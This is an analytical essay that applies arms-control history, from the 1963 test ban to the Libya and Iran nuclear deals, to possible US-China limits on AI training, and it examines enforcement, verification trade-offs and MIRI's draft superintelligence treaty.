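The enforcement argument holds that a pledge not to enforce a limit makes the limit worthless:

1. A state exceeds a limit whenever it gains more by doing so than it expects to lose.
2. It expects to lose something only if other states enforce the limit.
3. If it believes a pledge not to enforce the limit, it no longer expects that loss.
4. The limit then holds back nobody who wants to exceed it.

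The reciprocity argument comes from Osgood, who called his proposal "graduated reciprocation in tension reduction":

1. Two hostile states may both prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, but each suspects that the other's offers are tricks.
2. One of them can break the deadlock by announcing a small step and carrying it out on schedule, without waiting for the other to agree.
3. If the rival can see the step and knows that it was a real sacrifice, it becomes a little less suspicious and can risk a small step in return.
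4. The first state then takes a larger step, and the exchange continues until the two trust each other enough to sign an agreement.

The two arguments concern different kinds of restraint, so they conflict less than they seem to. Osgood wanted a state to hold back its own arms while keeping enough to retaliate. The enforcement argument is about a state that gives up retaliation. It therefore doesn't count against an American government stopping its own laboratories at some limit, inviting China to do the same, and still threatening to cut off chips if China goes further.

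### A rival that wants the limit anyway

The second premise of the enforcement argument is the weakest, because a state may lose by exceeding a limit even if nobody punishes it. Under the inequality used earlier, a rival that believes a blanket pledge still complies if *v*, its gain from exceeding the limit, is negative.

As an invented example, suppose a more powerful AI would give China an advantage worth 3, but building it carries a 5% chance of losing control of the system, a loss of 100. The expected loss is 5, so *v* is 3 − 5 = −2, and China stays within the limit without any threat.

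That calculation assumes that the US also stays within the limit. Suppose that if the US exceeded it, China would lose another 4 by staying behind. Much of the danger would already exist, so a Chinese project would add only 2 to China's expected loss. Exceeding the limit would then be worth 3 + 4 − 2 = 5. If China puts the chance of American cheating at *x*, it expects to gain 5*x* − 2(1 − *x*), or 7*x* − 2, by exceeding the limit. It complies only if *x* is below about 29%. A rival like this doesn't need to be threatened, but it does need good evidence that the other side is complying. A promise not to punish the rival doesn't provide that evidence.

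Fear of AI is also an unreliable substitute for enforcement because leaders may not share it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that everyone would lose a race to superintelligence. They still want military action available as a last resort, because some leaders may wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would benefit them.

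The history of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention suggests that it is reasonable to worry that a rival may want weapons one's own side considers of little use. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons, partly because his advisers saw little military use for them, and the convention does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

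The enforcement argument therefore fails only if the rival fears the technology, would still fear it after a change of leader, and can see that others are complying. Washington could not easily tell whether it faced such a rival, but it would lose little by making its pledge conditional on the rival keeping to the limit, since a rival that did not want to exceed the limit would never face the penalty.

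### Kennedy's test pause, 1963

On 10 June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so". He said the declaration was no substitute for a treaty, but he hoped it would help achieve one.

Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and the Soviet government soon stopped jamming most Western broadcasts. Ten days after the speech the two governments agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty before the end of the month, and it came into force in October. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni later called this period "the Kennedy experiment" and treated it as a successful trial of ideas like Osgood's.

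Several other things were pushing the United States and the Soviet Union towards a treaty. They had come close to war over Cuba eight months earlier, the Soviet Union was quarrelling with China, and both superpowers had completed large series of tests in 1962. Kennedy announced in the same speech that the Soviet Union had already agreed to high-level talks, so his pause cannot have caused them, though it probably made them easier by showing that he was serious.

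The US could also still threaten to resume testing during the pause. If the Soviet Union had tested in the atmosphere, the US could have detected the explosion from outside Soviet territory and resumed its own tests. An earlier pause had ended that way. The US, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty, but in September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly began a series of tests that included the most powerful nuclear explosion ever. The US resumed testing within weeks.

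The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground tests, which are hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The US had wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union would accept only two or three. The two countries then carried out more than a thousand underground tests, so the arms race continued where outside monitoring was weakest.

### Gorbachev's moratorium, 1985–87

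Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the US to join him. He extended the moratorium several times. The Reagan administration refused to join, and the US carried out more than 20 tests before the Soviet Union resumed its own in February 1987.

American officials said that the Soviet Union had hurried through its tests before stopping, that nobody could adequately verify a ban, and that the US needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones. The last reason most weakens the reciprocity argument, which assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint. Reagan's officials did not want a test ban, so proof of Soviet sincerity could not give them a reason to accept one.

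The moratorium had limited success. In 1986 the Soviet government let American scientists from a private organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, install earthquake sensors near its main test site. This weakened the claim that the Soviet Union would never accept monitoring on its territory. Formal talks on nuclear testing began in November 1987, and a month later the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty on intermediate-range missiles with extensive inspections. That treaty had many causes, and it would be an exaggeration to credit it to the moratorium.

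Gorbachev's losses from pausing nuclear tests were limited because he could resume testing whenever he liked, and eighteen months without tests did not make the Soviet arsenal obsolete. A state that showed restraint on AI by pausing its largest training runs could also restart them, but it could not recover the lost time, and a pause of the same length could leave it well behind.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

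On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the US would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same but did not make the American withdrawals depend on its answer. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later.

The United States and the Soviet Union withdrew thousands of warheads without a treaty or inspections. Bush wanted to act quickly because hardliners had attempted a coup in Moscow in August 1991 and the Soviet Union was breaking up. A treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate.

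Both sides had good reasons to get rid of these weapons anyway. American nuclear artillery in Germany no longer faced the threat of invasion, and Soviet leaders feared losing control of warheads spread across the republics. The lack of inspections mattered later, when American officials complained that Russia had not completed its withdrawals and could not prove that it had.

The 1991 exchange therefore supports the reciprocity argument only where both states already see the weapon as a liability. Some AI systems may fit that description. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US and China could start by jointly declaring that they will not be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Both countries would gain from that restraint. Starting with limits on training more capable models would be much harder, because each government regards this training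 as a source of strength.

### What Libya gave up and what it received

A state that accepts a limit has to consider what happens after it complies. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, after nine months of secret talks with British and American officials. It admitted inspectors, and in January 2004 American aircraft flew out centrifuge parts and documents. Libya later turned out to have hidden some chemical weapons, but it gave up the nuclear programme.

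In return, the US lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Bush had publicly promised better relations to leaders who gave up such weapons. Gaddafi had also asked for assurances that he would stay in power, but no published text included any.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Muammar Gaddafi. In March the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, and the US, France and Britain began air strikes. Within a month the three countries' leaders wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power. Rebels killed him in October.

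A few days after the first strikes on Libya, North Korea's foreign ministry said the disarmament deal had been a trick to make the country easier to attack. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, mocked Gaddafi for packing up his nuclear equipment and sending it to the West. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, said in 2017 that North Korea had learned from Libya never to give up nuclear weapons.

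Others doubt that Libya's experience changed much. Libya had never run a working enrichment plant, so Gaddafi gave up a distant chance of a bomb and enjoyed more than seven years of trade and diplomatic recognition. The 2011 intervention was a response to his attacks on Libyans, and he might have faced it even if he had kept his nuclear program. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, so the intervention cannot explain why it built one.

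These objections are fair, but they do less to reassure a government in Libya's position, which needs to know whether giving up a weapon will leave it exposed in a later, unrelated crisis. The promise to Libya did not cover that. A Chinese government that accepted limits on AI might ask whether the US would exploit China's weaker position in a dispute over Taiwan, and a promise that covered only AI would not rule that out.

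### What Iran gave up and what it received

The 2015 agreement with Iran was far more precise. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years (a bomb normally needs about 90%), to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, and to run about 5,000 centrifuges at its main plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency could inspect its facilities. The other parties lifted nuclear-related sanctions and kept a procedure for quickly restoring UN sanctions if Iran cheated.

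The agency repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to these limits. Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 anyway and reimposed American sanctions. Later that month his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, listed 12 demands that extended to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups in other countries. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year, then exceeded them step by step.

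The Iran nuclear agreement treated breaches unequally. If Iran cheated, UN Security Council sanctions could return. If the US broke its commitments, Iran could respond only by no longer complying itself, which gave the US a new reason to punish it.

By 2025 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%. Iran and the US had held five rounds of talks when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites that June, and the US then struck three nuclear facilities (Ebrahim and Salem 2026, *Trump confirms more talks with Iran as Tehran stands firm*). In September Britain, France and Germany completed the procedure for restoring UN sanctions.

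The US and Iran resumed talks in February 2026, with American warships off the Iranian coast. KIOS's *U.S. holds indirect talks with Iran, with a U.S. military commander present* (2026) quoted Iranian foreign minister Abbas Araghchi as saying that any dialogue required the other side to refrain from threats and pressure. The US again wanted to discuss missiles and armed groups, according to Reuters' *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*. A session on 26 February ended without an agreement (KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal*), and another war followed.

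By June the United States and Iran were negotiating in Switzerland, but they gave different accounts of what they had agreed. The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported that US Vice President JD Vance said inspectors would return to Iran. Iran's foreign ministry said only that it would deal with the inspectors' agency under existing rules and Iranian law. American officials said that the release of frozen Iranian money depended on future commitments, while Iran said that some of it had already been released. Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reported that in November Trump gave new signs of optimism about a settlement. By December he was less hopeful, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

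Some governments will conclude from this history that complying is not worthwhile, because Iran kept its word until 2018 and lost the benefits anyway. Others will conclude that a state should build a bomb quickly, since the US has not attacked North Korea, which has one. Still others will point out that Israel and the US attacked when Iran was far outside the 2015 limits, so the strikes punished defiance.

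The 2018 withdrawal gave other states reason to raise their estimate of *q*, the chance of punishment despite compliance, at least where the punishment is American sanctions. The 2025 strikes gave them reason to raise *p*, the chance of punishment for defiance. But Israel attacked while the US was negotiating, so the strikes also suggested that talks offer little protection. A state that has started to build a dangerous technology and is willing to bargain over it may be in the worst position, since it is threatening enough to be attacked but not yet strong enough to retaliate.

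### Inspections that help an attacker

The International Atomic Energy Agency has asked to inspect the sites bombed in 2025, and Iran was still refusing in February 2026. Inspectors could check whether Iran had kept to any new limit, and they might also learn what had survived the bombing and where it was.

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. Many scholars had blamed secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can prove it is not cheating by opening its territory to inspectors. They argue that states rarely do this because the information that proves compliance often helps an enemy to attack.

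An agreement therefore needs monitoring that reveals enough to deter the monitored state from cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state is tempted to use what it learns to attack.

Coe and Vaynman give the first requirement a mathematical form. Leaving out the lower value that states put on future gains, it says that a state keeps the agreement if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*))*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within a given period, *τ* is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, and *k* is the expense of trying. *G* is what the state gains from the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished, and *S* is the largest reward the agreement can offer it for complying. The left side is the reward the state can expect to lose by cheating. It loses the reward whether the attempt succeeds or the other side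 detects it first, because new weapons become obvious once they exist.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *λ* is 0.2, *G* is 40, *k* is 1 and *S* is 20. The right side is 7 and the left side is 4 + 16*τ*, so the state complies if *τ*, the chance of detection, is at least about 19%.

Now suppose that the monitoring state values the agreement at 30 and, when its chance of detecting cheating is 10%, values an attack at 25. Each 10-point increase in that chance requires inspections that also raise the value of an attack by 2. The state would be tempted to attack once the chance of detection rose above 35%, so any level between 19% and 35% would satisfy both sides. If the inspections revealed more about the site's defences, and each 10-point increase raised the value of an attack by 8, the upper limit would fall to about 16%. This is below the 19% minimum, so no level of monitoring would work,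 even though both states would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

A promise not to exploit the inspections would be least reliable in the second case, because the inspections increase what a state could gain by breaking it.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three periods. In the 1990s Iraq had nothing left to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the US to use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction left other governments unsure whether he had given up his weapons. Between the world wars France wanted inspections to confirm that Germany remained weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited the construction of large warships, which governments could check by spying. During the Cold War the superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could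 count from outside, and agreed to inspections only when these revealed little else.

This account fits the test-ban negotiations well. The superpowers banned the tests they could detect from abroad and deadlocked over those that required inspections. Historians could dispute parts of the account, since each failure also had political causes.

### What monitoring AI would reveal

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Clusters of 1,000 may or may not be detectable, and those below 100 could be quite difficult to find.

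The proposed ceiling on a training run is 10²⁴ operations, slightly below what some well-known models of 2025 used. By the proposal's estimate, 16 H100s would take two years to reach it. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s running at the same efficiency could reach it in about 1.2 days (730 × 16 ÷ 10,000), so outside monitoring alone could not enforce such a strict limit.

The same cluster would need more than three years to reach a limit a thousand times looser, so satellites and electricity records might be nearly enough to verify it. But that limit would allow models trained with about 250 times as much computation as DeepSeek's R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Governments that want a stricter limit would have to accept more intrusive verification.

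*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that inspectors inside a data centre could gather details of the hardware, its vulnerabilities and the site's security systems, all of which would be useful to an attacker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other data centres and sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets. This would protect military secrets, but inspectors could still learn how to attack the AI data centre itself.

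Engineers may be able to reduce the trade-off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices attached to chips that could prove, for example, that a training run had stayed below a given size. A data centre could be disconnected from outside networks and release only short, checkable statements of compliance, from which an attacker would learn very little. But the devices would have to resist tampering by a government, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that good ones would take two to five years to develop. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress.

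Even perfect devices could only monitor the chips that carry them. To rule out a secret project, inspectors would have to search places where no AI data centre is supposed to exist, and a suspicious government would want to start with military bases. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists other methods, including infrared satellite images and records from companies that supply data centres, but predicts that they would have difficulty detecting sites that are underwater or well hidden. Proof and security will probably continue to conflict most in the search for hidden sites.

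The overlap between civilian and military AI makes arms control harder. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control is hardest when a technology with this overlap is also spread throughout the economy and armed forces, because inspectors then see a lot of unrelated activity. Counting chips in large data centres avoids some of this difficulty, because inspectors don't have to decide what each model is for.

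### Enforcement in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is unusual in specifying how an AI limit would be enforced. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit.

Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against anyone who breaks these rules, including states that never joined. These actions may include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware. A state may act if it has "credible evidence" that another is carrying out or about to begin prohibited work aimed at superintelligence. The draft presumes this aim in any unauthorised AI development that exceeds its training limits, so an attacker would not have to prove it.

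Force is meant to be a last resort. Except in an emergency, a state should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. Any force it uses must be necessary and proportionate. The state must also publish a statement in which it names its targets, sets out the conditions for stopping, and commits to stopping once they are met.

The state that attacks also decides whether the evidence is good enough. An Executive Council, at first only the US and China, reviews the action afterwards. The council makes its main decisions by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. Other members of the treaty could complain but would have no vote.

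A compliant state gets some protection. It can keep running existing AI models under supervision. Other states may not use an enforcement action as a pretext for regime change or for taking territory, which would have addressed part of Gaddafi's worry. A compliant state can report misuse of Article XII and must receive an explanation within five days. Special inspections of suspected sites need the council's consent and cannot exceed 20 a year in any country.

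But the draft has no plain promise not to attack like the one India and Pakistan made. A compliant state has to infer its safety from the conditions under which violators may be attacked. It may not retaliate against an attack that meets those conditions, and the draft leaves unclear how it should respond, before the council has ruled, to an attack it considers a mistake. A country that leaves the treaty must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and it can still be attacked if it later tries to build superintelligence.

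The draft also accepts the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe and strongly favors exposure. Members must supply the location, type and quantity of the chips in their large clusters and update the list every 90 days. The treaty's technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that chips gathered in a few places are easier to monitor and to disable. They cite the 2025 attacks on Iran as a precedent for enforcement, which may worry Chinese officials.

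If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, has a related version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, that differs in some of these respects. Its 15-member council decides most questions by majority, so neither Washington nor Beijing could block a finding alone. Its inspection agency would keep information about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation. A compliant state would be safer under this version, but the US and China might trust it less, since each would depend on an international agency to tell it whether the other was cheating.

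### Five conditions for a credible pledge

These cases and the earlier inequality suggest five conditions for a pledge that supports a limit.

- *A stated limit.* A rival cannot stay on the safe side of a line that nobody has drawn.
- *Observable compliance.* The state that made the pledge must be able to recognise a rival that is complying, or it may punish one by mistake. It must manage this without learning so much that an attack becomes attractive.
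- *Restraint tied to the limit.* The promise should hold for as long as the rival complies, and lapse if it does not.
- *A known response to breach.* The rival must expect exceeding the limit to bring a loss. The response should also be limited, so that a small or disputed breach does not start a war.
- *Protection against later demands.* The rival needs some reason to think that its compliance will not lead to a lower limit or to demands about something else.

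The table compares three agreements on these conditions. All three had a clear limit, and other governments could see fairly well whether each was followed, so the agreements differ mainly in the last three conditions.

| Condition | Test ban, 1963 | Libya, 2003 | Iran, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated limit | No tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | No nuclear or chemical weapons, and no longer-range missiles | Caps on enrichment, uranium stocks and centrifuges |
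| Observable compliance | Yes, from abroad | Mostly, through inspections and removals | Yes, through inspections |
| Restraint tied to the limit | Yes, each side held back while the other did | Loosely, through a promise of better relations | Yes, through sanctions relief |
| Known response to breach | The other side could resume tests | None in public | UN sanctions could return if Iran cheated |
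| Protection against later demands | The US, Britain and the Soviet Union each had to approve any change | None in public | None that bound a new US president |
| What happened | The three kept to the ban | NATO countries intervened in 2011 | The US withdrew in 2018 |

Three cases are too few to prove that the conditions are sufficient. The test ban was also between two states of similar strength, each able to punish the other, while Libya and Iran each faced a much stronger state. The 1991 withdrawals largely succeeded despite meeting few of the conditions, which suggests that the conditions are unnecessary when both states want to get rid of a weapon.

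### Which conditions AI can meet now

Governments could already state a numerical limit on training computation or on the quantity of chips in a building. The US and China have not agreed to either limit, and the dialogue they announced in September 2026 is not a negotiation over limits.

The United States and China could tie restraint to a limit on AI training fairly easily, by making chip licences or mineral exports depend on it and saying in advance that a breach would suspend them. The obstacle is political, because the main American controls still apply regardless of what Chinese laboratories train.

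Governments could probably check compliance with a loose limit on AI development from outside now, but a strict limit would require inspectors or tamper-resistant devices, as well as a search for hidden sites.

Protection against later demands is the hardest condition to meet for AI because algorithms keep improving, a problem that did not arise with nuclear tests. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. A ceiling fixed at 10²⁴ operations would therefore allow steadily more capable models, and a promise never to lower it would gradually defeat the ceiling's purpose. But if the US asked for a lower ceiling every year, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that each concession had invited another demand.

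To avoid this, the draft would ban most research into better algorithms, a ban that would be much harder to verify than a count of chips. It would also let the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The US and China could each veto a permanent change, which would give them, but not other members, the protection that the three original parties to the 1963 treaty had.

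Negotiators could instead write the reductions into the original agreement. If the ceiling fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about 3.3 × 10²³ operations after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. China would know the full extent of the reductions when it signed, and it could treat any demand for a faster reduction as a breach of the American pledge. The schedule would still depend on a forecast. If algorithms improved faster than expected, one side would have to reopen the agreement or accept more powerful AI than it had intended to allow.

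*Enemies in Agreement*, New Books Network's summary of a 2026 book by Vaynman, reports her finding that uncertainty after a change of leader or a period of unrest can make adversaries more willing to accept arms control. The Iranian case shows that a change of government can also hurt arms control. A pledge on AI limits would have to survive at least one change of American president, because a schedule of yearly reductions would probably run past the term of the president who signed it.
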